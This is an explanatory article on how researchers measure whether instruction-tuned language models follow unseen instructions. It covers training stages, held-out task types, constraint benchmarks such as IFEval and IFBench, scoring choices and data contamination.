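# Measuring how well instruction-tuned models follow unseen instructions

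## What instruction tuning is and what counts as an unseen instruction

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks. Developers give the model instructions paired with good responses and adjust it until it produces responses like them. The training set holds thousands or millions of requests, but users will send others. Researchers have been testing since about 2021 whether models follow these unseen instructions, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as unseen. An instruction might apply a familiar task to new text, such as summarising a letter the model hasn't seen, or it might add a new constraint, such as summarising the letter without repeating a word.

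### What each stage of training changes

Instruction tuning starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Nothing in this process favours answering a question over following it with more questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The model has often learned the answer, though. In another of Lambert's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and the calendar of 2009. *Training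 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the basic form of instruction tuning, keeps the prediction objective and changes the text. Each training example is a prompt *x* and a response *y*, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In the conventional recipe, as *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes it, only the response tokens count towards the error:

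loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The model therefore learns to reproduce the given responses, along with their typical length and layout.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, so the model also gets evidence about what to avoid. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model writes a response and a program checks it, for example, whether a sum is right or whether there are exactly three paragraphs. If the response passes, the model gets a reward, even if the prose is bad.

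Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, released the model at every stage of such a pipeline, which lets one see roughly what each stage contributes. They used about 939,000 prompts for SFT and selected about 354,000 examples for preference tuning, then finished with RLVR. These are the scores of their 8-billion-parameter model:

| After | IFEval (checkable constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 (a model judge compares responses) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Safety average |
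| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| RLVR | 82.4 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 85.5 |

Preference tuning nearly tripled the AlpacaEval score. RLVR improved scores most in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The safety score fell at both steps.

This order is a convention, and some developers depart from it. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of OLMo 3 7B that went from base model to reinforcement learning without SFT. A "base" model may now have been trained on instruction data too. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately put instruction data into the base model's "midtraining", a 100-billion-token stage that follows general pretraining. An evaluator who searches only the SFT data for a test instruction can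 therefore miss it in data from another training stage.

### The parts of an instruction

The instruction "Summarise this letter in two sentences" has four parts that can vary separately. The task is the operation, summarising. The input is the letter. The constraint is the requirement on the response, which has a type (a limit on the number of sentences) and a value (two). The wording is how the request is phrased, which can change completely while the other parts stay the same.

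Test builders rely on this separation between task and constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, write a prompt as a task *t* plus one or more constraints *c*, and check each *c* with a short program. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) has a language model rewrite the task description of an existing prompt but leave the constraints unchanged, so that the same program can grade responses to both prompts.

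In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), an instruction consists of a task definition, 57 words long on average, and examples of correct and incorrect outputs. A model that does well on this collection may be learning from the examples as much as from the definition.

### Degrees of novelty

Whether an instruction is unseen depends on what the training set contained. Suppose a training set has many letters with summaries of one to three sentences, and the request always opens with "Summarise". It also has stories in lower case, but no lower-case summaries. No example forbids repeated words or asks for a reply to a letter, and every response has correct spelling. For this training set, "Summarise this letter in two sentences" is a seen instruction, and each of the following is unseen in a different respect.

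| What is new | Unseen variant |
| --- | --- |
| Input | "Summarise this letter in two sentences", with a letter from outside the training set |
| Wording | "What does this letter boil down to? Two sentences, please." |
| Value in a known constraint | "Summarise this letter in nine sentences." |
| Combination | "Summarise this letter in two sentences, all in lower case." |
| Constraint type | "Summarise this letter in two sentences without using any word twice." |
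| Task type | "Draft a reply to this letter in two sentences." |
| Conflict with a trained habit | "Summarise this letter in two sentences and misspell a word in each." |

Testing on new inputs is standard in machine learning, but success on them does not show whether a model follows instructions. A model that ignored the request and briefly summarised every letter would pass. Testing with a reworded instruction exposes a model that has tied the task to one phrase.

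A new value can make a familiar instruction harder to follow. A model can satisfy "two sentences" by having learned to be brief, but that doesn't help it write nine. Pyatkin and colleagues tested the effect of new values by training a model on limits such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then testing it with N between 1 and 20. The model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

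An instruction can be unseen because it combines familiar parts in a new way, or because it asks for a type of constraint or task that has no examples in the training set. In the second case, the model must rely on what it has learned about language and about following instructions in general.

The misspelled summary differs from all of these because every response in the training set trained the model to spell correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, collects cases of this sort. Its builders listed the conventions that annotators follow when writing SFT responses, then reversed them to get requests such as code without comments or deliberately wrong answers. They call failure on these requests "cognitive inertia". A model may fail because it did not understand the request or because the habit was too strong, and the score alone does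 not distinguish the two.

The table runs roughly from the least departure to the greatest, not from easiest to hardest. Writing a two-sentence reply is probably easier for most models than writing one of exactly nine sentences. Difficulty also varies a good deal within a row. When Pyatkin and colleagues removed whole categories of constraints from training, performance hardly changed without the letter-case constraints but dropped substantially without the length constraints.

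Test sets often mix several rows. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) is unusually clear that its 36 unseen instructions differ from the training instructions "both in surface form and output requirements". Training used narrative directions, while the test asks for outputs such as strict JSON (a structured data format) or a numeric rating. This mix resembles real use, but a low average score could come from the terse phrasing, the strict format or both.

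A deeper objection is that people set the boundaries between task types, and set them in different places. Wang and colleagues sort 1,616 tasks into 76 types; by their count, FLAN, an earlier collection of 62 tasks, has 12. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue that such boundaries matter little to a model, which only processes tokens. They tuned LLaMA-2-7B on training examples in different orders and tracked its error on unseen tasks. The error dropped suddenly when training reached examples that closely resembled the test items, whatever their task label. He and colleagues conclude that the generalisation was never truly "zero-shot" (achieved without relevant examples).

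This is a good reason to distrust the word "unseen" on its own, but the degrees are still useful because similarity measures only how close the nearest training example is. An evaluator who wants to know why a model failed also needs to know which part of the request changed.

### Scoring a model on unseen tasks

Let *S* be the set of seen tasks and *U* the set of unseen tasks, with no task in both. Each task *t* has an instruction I(t) and a collection of pairs (x, y), where *x* is an input and *y* an acceptable output. Developers train a model *M* only on pairs from tasks in *S*. The evaluator then gives the model the instruction and an input from a task in *U*, and measures how close the output M(I(t), x) is to *y*.

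Wang et al. average the resulting scores over the tasks in *U*. He et al. instead count the model as generalising to a task if its score exceeds a set threshold. An average can hide a task on which the model fails completely, while the results of the second method depend on the threshold chosen. The same definition works for other degrees of novelty if *S* and *U* contain, for example, constraint types instead of tasks.

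Neither version says what a good score is. Tk-Instruct, the 11-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues tuned, scored 62.0 on 119 unseen English tasks. The metric was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Is 62.0 high? They supplied the figures that make it readable:

| System | ROUGE-L on the unseen tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the output of an example in the prompt | 28.5 |
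| T5, the untuned counterpart | 30.2 |
| Tk-Instruct, tuned on other tasks | 62.0 |
| T5, trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

The untuned model scored 30.2 points, barely better than blind copying, which is weak evidence that it could do the tasks at all. The model trained directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each, gives a rough ceiling 44.1 points higher. Tuning on other tasks gained 31.8 of those points, or 72%. An evaluator who doesn't have the untuned score may credit tuning with abilities that the base model already had. Hard tasks or a crude metric can also cause a shortfall, which looks like a failure to generalise if there is no ceiling to compare it with.

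Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models consistently beat their own tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt had no worked examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The tuned models caught up only when the prompt included examples, so an evaluator who tried a single prompt format could have reported either result. When the base model has already trained on instruction data, as in Olmo 3, comparing it with the tuned model also understates the overall contribution of instruction data.

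### Narrowing

An evaluator who has the model's scores from before tuning can also ask whether tuning narrowed the model. Narrowing means that a model handles a smaller range of tasks or instructions well after fine-tuning. Forgetting, a related term, means that the model no longer does a particular thing it used to do correctly.

For each task *t*, let Δ(t) be the score after tuning minus the score before. A test of generalisation checks whether Δ is positive on the tasks in *U*. But *U* is a selection too, usually made by people who had the aims of the training in mind, and a model can improve on every task in it while getting worse on tasks that nobody thought to include. After tuning, the invented letter-summariser might be able to manage nine sentences and lower case but no longer be able to write a long story, and a test built from variants of the summary request would show only the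 improvement.

Further training can lower a model's scores on some tests while raising or barely changing its scores on others. Pyatkin and colleagues report that RLVR on constraints raised a Tülu model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. In *InstructReplay* (2026), fine-tuning on short factual answers cut scores by 35 points on average when the model had to write its answer, but changed its score on a multiple-choice test by no more than three points. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, which they called an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training.

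The same evaluation therefore needs to answer both questions. A gain on unseen instructions shows that something carried over from training, but only tests of other abilities can show what the training made worse.

Both matter for a deployed assistant because the requests keep changing. *TCIA* (2025) describes a company's in-house task on which users started asking for numbered lists instead of bullet points, or added a maximum length. Models tuned on one fixed instruction almost always failed to follow the changed instructions.

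Safety training depends on the same kind of transfer, with more at stake. Ouyang and colleagues noted that having people supervise a model on every task it performs would be too expensive. Developers therefore reinforce good behaviour in chosen situations and assume it will carry over to the rest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption "Training-Situation-generalization".

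Test prompts can come from categories that are rare in the training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. The paper's staged training method still transferred well to those categories, cutting harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found less reliable transfer. Midtraining meant to instil good motives generalised inconsistently to behaviour that the researchers could not demonstrate explicitly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. Most of the midtraining results come from a single training run per condition in one fairly simple scenario, so they are better evidence that such transfer can fail than of how often it does.

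## Holding out whole types of task

The first large experiments on instruction tuning, in 2021 and 2022, tested models on task types that were missing from their training data. Such a test needs an evaluator who controls the tuning, because the surest way to know that a type is missing is to take it out. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect many datasets and write instructions for each.
2. Group the datasets by task type.
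3. Choose a group to test, and remove it from the training data along with any group that closely resembles it.
4. Tune the base model on the remaining groups.
5. Give the tuned model instructions and inputs from the removed group, without further training, and score its answers. Score the base model on the same items.
6. Restore the group, remove another, and tune again from the original base model.

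The design comes from FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, or instructions with slots for the dataset's text. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belonged to, whereas some earlier work had required only that the dataset itself be absent. Each cluster they tested therefore needed its own tuned model, and tuning one took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

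Wei and colleagues also removed task clusters that were closely related to the one being tested. Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrase detection means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Training on either task gives practice at the other, so they dropped the paraphrase cluster when they tested NLI and dropped the NLI cluster when they tested paraphrase detection. To test reading comprehension that requires common sense, they dropped both the ordinary reading comprehension cluster and the commonsense cluster.

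Some leakage between types probably remained. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so that a sentiment dataset also produced requests to write a film review. These templates add variety, but they also mean that a cluster can include training on a kind of task that its label doesn't cover. In *OPT-IML*, a similar project at Meta, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) checked their templates by hand and deleted the ones that changed the task.

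### Removing a dataset or removing a type

Suppose a training collection has film reviews and restaurant reviews, each labelled positive or negative. It also has product reviews with star ratings, filed under "rating prediction", and a dozen datasets for summarising and translation. An evaluator wants to know whether a tuned model can judge restaurant reviews as an unseen task. Half of the reviews are positive, so guessing scores 50, and the base model scores 55. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

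| Removed from training | Score on restaurant reviews | Gain over the base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant reviews | 91 | 36 |
| Restaurant and film reviews | 70 | 15 |
| Restaurant and film reviews, product ratings | 61 | 6 |

None of the three models trained on restaurant reviews, so the task could be called "unseen" for all of them. But the model that gained 36 points had already learned to judge sentiment by training on film reviews, and it applied that skill to restaurant reviews. Only the last model had to work out from the instruction what judging sentiment involves, and it gained six points.

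Iyer and colleagues sorted 1,991 tasks into more than 100 categories and scored three levels separately: tasks from categories absent from training, new tasks from trained categories, and new items from trained tasks. Two of the test datasets require step-by-step reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 on them when its training included no datasets of that kind, and 31.6 when other reasoning datasets made up 1 to 4% of the training data. The two test datasets were unseen both times. Some of the rise probably comes from learning to lay out a chain of reasoning, since answers score higher when their wording overlaps with a reference answer.

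Holding out a single dataset is still common, and it's the right test for some purposes. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025) trains on three of four clinical datasets and tests on the fourth, which suits a hospital that wants to know how well a model will handle records from elsewhere. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trains nine versions of a hate-speech model, each without one dataset, and they generally beat the untuned model. The paper marks two test sets as containing a task with no similar task in training, which implies that the other tasks do have one. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (2026) has an "unseen-task" test whose broad task types can overlap with those in training. The paper states this, but a reader who sees only the label would expect whole types of task to be held out.

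Tasks of different types can also share text. A question-answering dataset and a question-writing dataset may draw on the same passages, so test passages could appear in the training data. When Wang and colleagues split Super-NaturalInstructions, they removed every training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task. That left 757 training tasks for the English test and 1,271 for the test in other languages. Iyer and colleagues instead searched for shared runs of 13 tokens, and inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks in which more than 1% of the test items overlapped. Neither check covers the base model's pretraining text, which can also be contaminated.

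### What the early models achieved

FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's untuned model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues counted FLAN's score with whichever template did best on a development set, so the result depends on a few labelled examples of the supposedly unseen task. The comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative because only the tuning differs. Tuning improved the scores on most datasets, but FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that tested commonsense reasoning or coreference, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. These tasks took the form of unfinished sentences, which a base model already knows how to complete, so the instructions were largely redundant.

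At about the same time, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reduced the training needed by tuning a single 11-billion-parameter model, T0, with four task types held out at once: NLI, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. They reported the median score over all templates instead of choosing one. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. When the team removed the instructions from its prompts, median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93%. A model can therefore score low on a held-out type because the instruction is unhelpful, even when it has the ability to do the task.

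Sanh and colleagues admit that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy. They grouped datasets by format because grouping by skill was harder. Commonsense datasets, for example, range from grade-school science to US cultural norms. They held out sentence completion because it might be too similar to NLI.

Super-NaturalInstructions made the test much broader. Wang and colleagues set aside 154 of its 1,616 tasks, covering 12 of the 76 task types, and sampled at most 100 items from each. The answers range from one-word labels to whole sentences, so they needed a metric that could handle both, and chose ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference answer, with gaps allowed. If that series has *m* words:

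precision P = m / (words in the response)

recall R = m / (words in the reference)

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

For a one-word label, ROUGE-L amounts to marking the answer right or wrong. For longer answers it can mislead. If the reference is "The flight leaves on Monday" and the model writes "The flight leaves on Friday", four of the five words match and the score is 80. Copying the input also scores well on tasks such as grammar correction, where the right answer is nearly identical to it. Still, when Wang and colleagues had people compare the responses with the references, the systems' ratings correlated almost perfectly with their ROUGE-L scores (0.998). The metric seems reliable for comparing systems over the whole collection but less so for judging a single task.

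| System | 119 English tasks | 35 tasks in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copy the output of an example in the prompt | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 | – |
| mTk-Instruct (multilingual), 13 billion | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Model trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

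The copying baselines matter most in the right-hand column, for languages other than English. InstructGPT scored about the same there as in English, but it beat the better copying baseline by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.6 points in English.

Tk-Instruct led InstructGPT by 9.9 points in English with about a sixteenth of the parameters. It is unclear how much of that lead reflects better generalisation to new task types, because Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks laid out exactly like the test, with a definition followed by two solved examples. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, InstructGPT had not. T0's score suggests that layout matters a lot. T0 started from the same family of base models as Tk-Instruct and had also had instruction tuning, yet it scored 32.3, about two points above the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the different style of its training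 prompts explains the low score. They also found that solved examples help. A 3-billion-parameter model trained and tested with definitions alone scored 45.0, against 54.3 for a version that also had two examples. Part of the headline score therefore measures how well a model imitates examples.

### Whether more tasks and larger models help

If instruction tuning teaches a general skill, training on more types of task should improve performance on the types held out. Wei and colleagues tested this by holding out three clusters of tasks and adding the other seven to the training data one at a time. The average score on the held-out clusters kept rising with no sign of levelling off, though sentiment analysis added little. Held-out scores also dropped substantially when the training examples lacked instructions.

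Wang and colleagues found the same trend on a larger scale. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by a roughly constant amount, up to all 757. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 when tuned on all 757 tasks, while the larger T5-3B scored 48.4 with 128. Gu, Ke and colleagues (2022) reused T0's split in *Learning Instructions with Unlabeled Data for Zero-Shot Cross-Task Generalization* and also found that the number of training instructions largely determined the best score a model could reach.

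Iyer and colleagues scored their three levels separately, so they could see which ones improved. More training tasks raised scores on categories absent from training and on new tasks from trained categories, but not on the trained tasks themselves. Adding whole categories had a less consistent effect. It raised scores when the prompt had no examples, but tended to lower them slightly when the prompt had five.

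The early results conflict on the effect of model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. Tuning improved the two largest models on the held-out clusters but made the three smaller ones worse. They tentatively suggested that the training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity.

Other studies found gains at model sizes where FLAN's experiment found harm. Sanh and colleagues improved a 3-billion-parameter model, and Gu and colleagues raised a 700-million-parameter model's average from 43.0 to 51.5 by tuning it with only 100 examples per dataset. Small size therefore can't fully explain the harm in FLAN's experiment. Sanh and colleagues point out that their base model, T5, has a different architecture and had learned to fill in missing words before it learned to continue text. Their prompts were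 also more varied. They did not test which of these differences mattered. Evaluators therefore need to score the base model at the size actually in use, because a gain at 137 billion parameters doesn't guarantee one at 8 billion.

### How far similarity explains success

Removing a task type doesn't remove every training example that resembles the test items. To measure how much this resemblance matters, He et al. converted each example to an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. They then ranked the training examples by a combination of their average distance to the test set and their distance to the nearest test item. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on the same examples in three orders: nearest first, farthest first and random.

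The error on unseen tasks fell fastest and reached its lowest level when the nearest examples came first. Putting the farthest examples first gave the worst results. Ranking individual examples worked better than ranking whole tasks, which suggests that useful similarities exist between examples from tasks with different labels.

Another of their experiments is stronger evidence because it changed which examples the model received as well as their order. One model trained only on distant examples, and a second trained on distant examples and then near ones. The two models had similar errors on the unseen tasks until about step 950, when the second model reached the near examples and its error dropped further.

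This is good evidence that resemblance contributes to success on "unseen" tasks, but not that it fully explains that success. He and colleagues also report that scores on the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 in the first ten training steps, or 160 examples. That seems too few to teach a model the operations in 12 task categories. More likely, the base model could already perform many of them and learned from the examples what form an answer should take. Their main measure, the model's error in predicting the reference answer, would fall whether the model learned the operations or only the form. The embeddings don't separate these explanations either, since two texts can be close because they share a subject, a format or an operation. He and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few experiments, all on one 7-billion-parameter model, and that their distance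 measure has little theory behind it.

Results from a different field also suggest that fine-tuning still helps, but less, on tasks that are less like those in the training data. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) tunes a model to predict how individuals behave in psychology experiments. The tuned model beat the earlier Centaur model and the general-purpose Qwen3-8B even on kinds of experiment absent from its fine-tuning data, but by less than when that data included the same family of experiments.

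An evaluator can check for this by plotting each test item's score against its distance from the nearest training example. If the model succeeds only on items near the training data, holding out the task type has not kept the answers out of that data. If it also improves on distant items, that is better evidence that it is following the instruction.

### After training sets covered most task types

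The results on variety gave developers a reason to train on every task type they could find, which left few to hold out. The T0 project is a small-scale example of this trade-off. It also released T0++, which was trained on more datasets than T0 and did better on most of the additional tasks the researchers tried. Of the four task types held out of T0's training, only NLI was also held out of T0++'s.

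By 2023, NLI was also being used for training. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe a set of 1,836 tasks that combines the data from FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions with added dialogue, reasoning and programming data. They estimate that it includes about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML, the other very large collection of the time. Their "held-in" tests are question answering and NLI. Their "held-out" tests are two outside benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks).

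This is a weaker kind of holding out. The MMLU questions were absent from training, but question answering was one of the most heavily trained types of task. Iyer and colleagues put MMLU in their middle level, as a new task from a trained category. A model could therefore have generalised to held-out tasks under one project's definition but only to a new dataset under the other's.

Longpre and colleagues found effects on outside benchmarks that did not show up in their held-in tests. When they left out training examples that reverse a task, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, the held-in score without examples in the prompt stayed at 73.8, while the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. Judging by the held-in tests alone, they would have had no reason to keep those examples. Held-in scores also peaked at around 200 training tasks, while MMLU scores for most model sizes were still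 rising at 1,836.

Other changes have made the original design even harder to apply. Newer instruction data often consists of conversations, which nobody has sorted into task types, and many developers don't publish their data. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether InstructGPT had already been trained on their test tasks. Developers such as the Olmo 3 team now also include instruction data in earlier training stages, so removing a task type from the SFT data doesn't remove it from those stages. A clean test would require removing it from every stage and repeating the stages that use the most compute, once for each held-out group of tasks.

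Researchers still use the design in 2025 and 2026, mostly to further train existing models for narrow fields. Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025) follow it most closely in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, which covers business processes, such as approving an order before paying the invoice. They put five tasks into three groups: spotting steps in the wrong order, predicting the next step, and reconstructing a whole process from a list of its steps. They then train on two groups and test on the third. Tuning considerably improved prediction and reconstruction, but its effect on spotting errors varied from model to model. The groups involve different operations, but all five tasks derive from one collection of process models, so the rule that Wang and colleagues applied to shared sources would leave nothing to train on.

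Results for argumentation tasks are less encouraging. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) collected 46 of these tasks in *ArgBench*, such as finding the claims in a text or writing a counterargument. They held out one task for each of five skills, tuned models on the others, and compared the results with models trained directly on the held-out task. They describe generalisation as limited, though better on some reasoning and quality-rating tasks. It was limited even though similar tasks stayed in training. For example, one held-out task is to divide web texts into argumentative and other passages, and three more datasets for dividing texts in this way remained in the collection. There is therefore little reason to expect better transfer with a stricter split.

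*ArgInstruct* (2025), also about argumentation, shows why the two kinds of test need separate scores. Models tuned only on a set of existing argumentation tasks did best on new items from those tasks. When the ranking also included unseen tasks, the best models overall were those also trained on machine-generated argumentation tasks and general instructions. A team that tested only new items would therefore have chosen a different training set.

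Researchers also use the old test sets without the training split that came with them. *REFINE-AF* (2025) tests its models on the 119 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where they beat an earlier method in 10 of the 12 categories. But a model generated the training instructions, so Wang and colleagues' separation of training and test tasks does not cover them. An evaluator would have to search these instructions for the 12 test categories before calling the tasks unseen.

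Researchers now also use this design in reinforcement learning, because programs can generate as many tasks of a chosen kind as an experiment needs. *LatentGym* (2026) has four game-like environments, including hangman and word ladder. It trains a model on three, tests it on the fourth, and compares it with the untuned Qwen3-8B. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains on 13 kinds of generated puzzle and tests on tasks progressively less like them: harder puzzles of the same kinds, new kinds from the same broad categories, and outside benchmarks such as answering questions about images. Qwen3-8B's original training data surely included text about hangman, so even here "unseen" means only that the game was missing from the latest round of training. Only the improvement over the untuned model's score on the held-out game counts as transfer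 from the other three.

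## Holding out types of constraint

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still write an instruction that its developers probably never trained it on. One easy way is to add an unfamiliar constraint to a familiar task. Most models have been trained extensively on summarising, but probably not on ending every sentence of a summary with an emoji. These tests usually use constraints that a short program can check, so they don't need human graders or a model judge.

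### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval, the best known of these tests, from 25 constraint types and 541 prompts. They chose constraints that a program can check, such as word counts or the absence of commas, because a program gives the same result every time and anyone can run it. Human grading, they argued, is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and model judges make mistakes. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", are also too vague to grade consistently.

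The 25 types cover keywords, length, letter case, punctuation, language, format (such as bullet points or JSON), added content (such as a postscript), fixed openings and endings, and a few combinations (such as repeating the request before answering it). Most take a value, such as the N in "at most N words".

Zhou and colleagues appended one to three random constraints to each request. Some random combinations would be contradictory, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find illogical prompts and removed them. They then had a model reword the rest to avoid repeating the same phrasing, and checked and edited every prompt by hand. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three, which makes 834 constraints in all.

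### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it fails some responses that a person would accept. For example, if the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the check fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type.

Loose scoring runs the same check on eight versions of the response: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any version passes. This lets a response pass despite a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it also lets some real failures pass. For example, if the limit is 50 words, a 56-word response with ten words in its first line fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring, because removing that line leaves 46 words. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues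 treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

The evaluator must also choose what to count. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints met across the test. Suppose a test has two prompts, one with a single constraint and one with three, and the model meets only the first prompt's constraint. Its prompt-level accuracy is 50% and its constraint-level accuracy is 25%. Some later tests use a third measure, which averages the share of constraints met in each prompt. The table also shows a case in which the model meets two of the second prompt's three constraints.

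| Constraints met | Prompt-level accuracy | Constraint-level accuracy | Average of the prompts' shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1, and 0 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 of 1, and 2 of 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/6 |

These choices make a large difference to published scores. On the same set of responses, Google's PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% at prompt level with strict scoring and 59.1% at constraint level with loose scoring. GPT-4's scores ranged from 76.9% to 85.4%. An "IFEval score" reported without its level and scoring method could be any of the four combinations.

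The two levels can also show whether constraints are harder to meet in combination. If a model met each constraint with probability *p*, regardless of the others in the prompt, its expected prompt-level accuracy on IFEval would be:

(305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541

GPT-4's strict constraint-level accuracy was 83.6%, from which the formula gives a prompt-level accuracy of 76.4%. The actual figure was 76.9%. For PaLM 2 S, the formula gives 43.5%, and the actual figure was 43.1%. The constraints in IFEval therefore seem to have been about as hard in combination as on their own, and a low prompt-level score mostly reflects the number of constraints a response could fail.

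### IFBench and its new types

By 2025 IFEval had become too easy, and some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80%. Developers had also been training for it. Pyatkin and colleagues point to the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraints. A high score no longer showed that a model could follow a type of constraint it hadn't been trained on.

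Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, to test how well models follow types they haven't seen. They asked people who use language models which constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a short Python function could check. They deliberately included hard constraints, such as writing twice as many statements as questions or alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables.

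They attached most of these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that neither the request nor the constraint would be in anyone's training data. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. In eleven "custom" types, the constraint is the whole prompt, for example to count from 10 to 50 and print only the multiples of seven. The test has 300 prompts, 256 with one constraint and 44 with two.

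IFBench also has a multi-turn version. The conversation already contains a request and a response, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets the constraint, so the model no longer has to do the task and meet the constraint at the same time.

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further types, called IFTrain, and describe them as separate from the test types. The two lists are closer than that suggests:

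| Type in IFTrain | Type in IFBench |
| --- | --- |
| Put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use no word twice | Use no word more than N times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Copy a span of the text, located by counting characters | Copy a span of the text, located by counting words |

Most IFBench types have no close counterpart in IFTrain, but an evaluator who trains a model on IFTrain should score the types that do separately. Success on those types shows that the model can apply a practised skill to a harder or slightly altered version of a constraint it trained on, which is easier than following a new kind of constraint.

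### What the gap between the tests measures

Tülu 3 8B scores far lower on IFBench than on IFEval at every stage of its training:

| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 55.6 |
| RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 53.5 |

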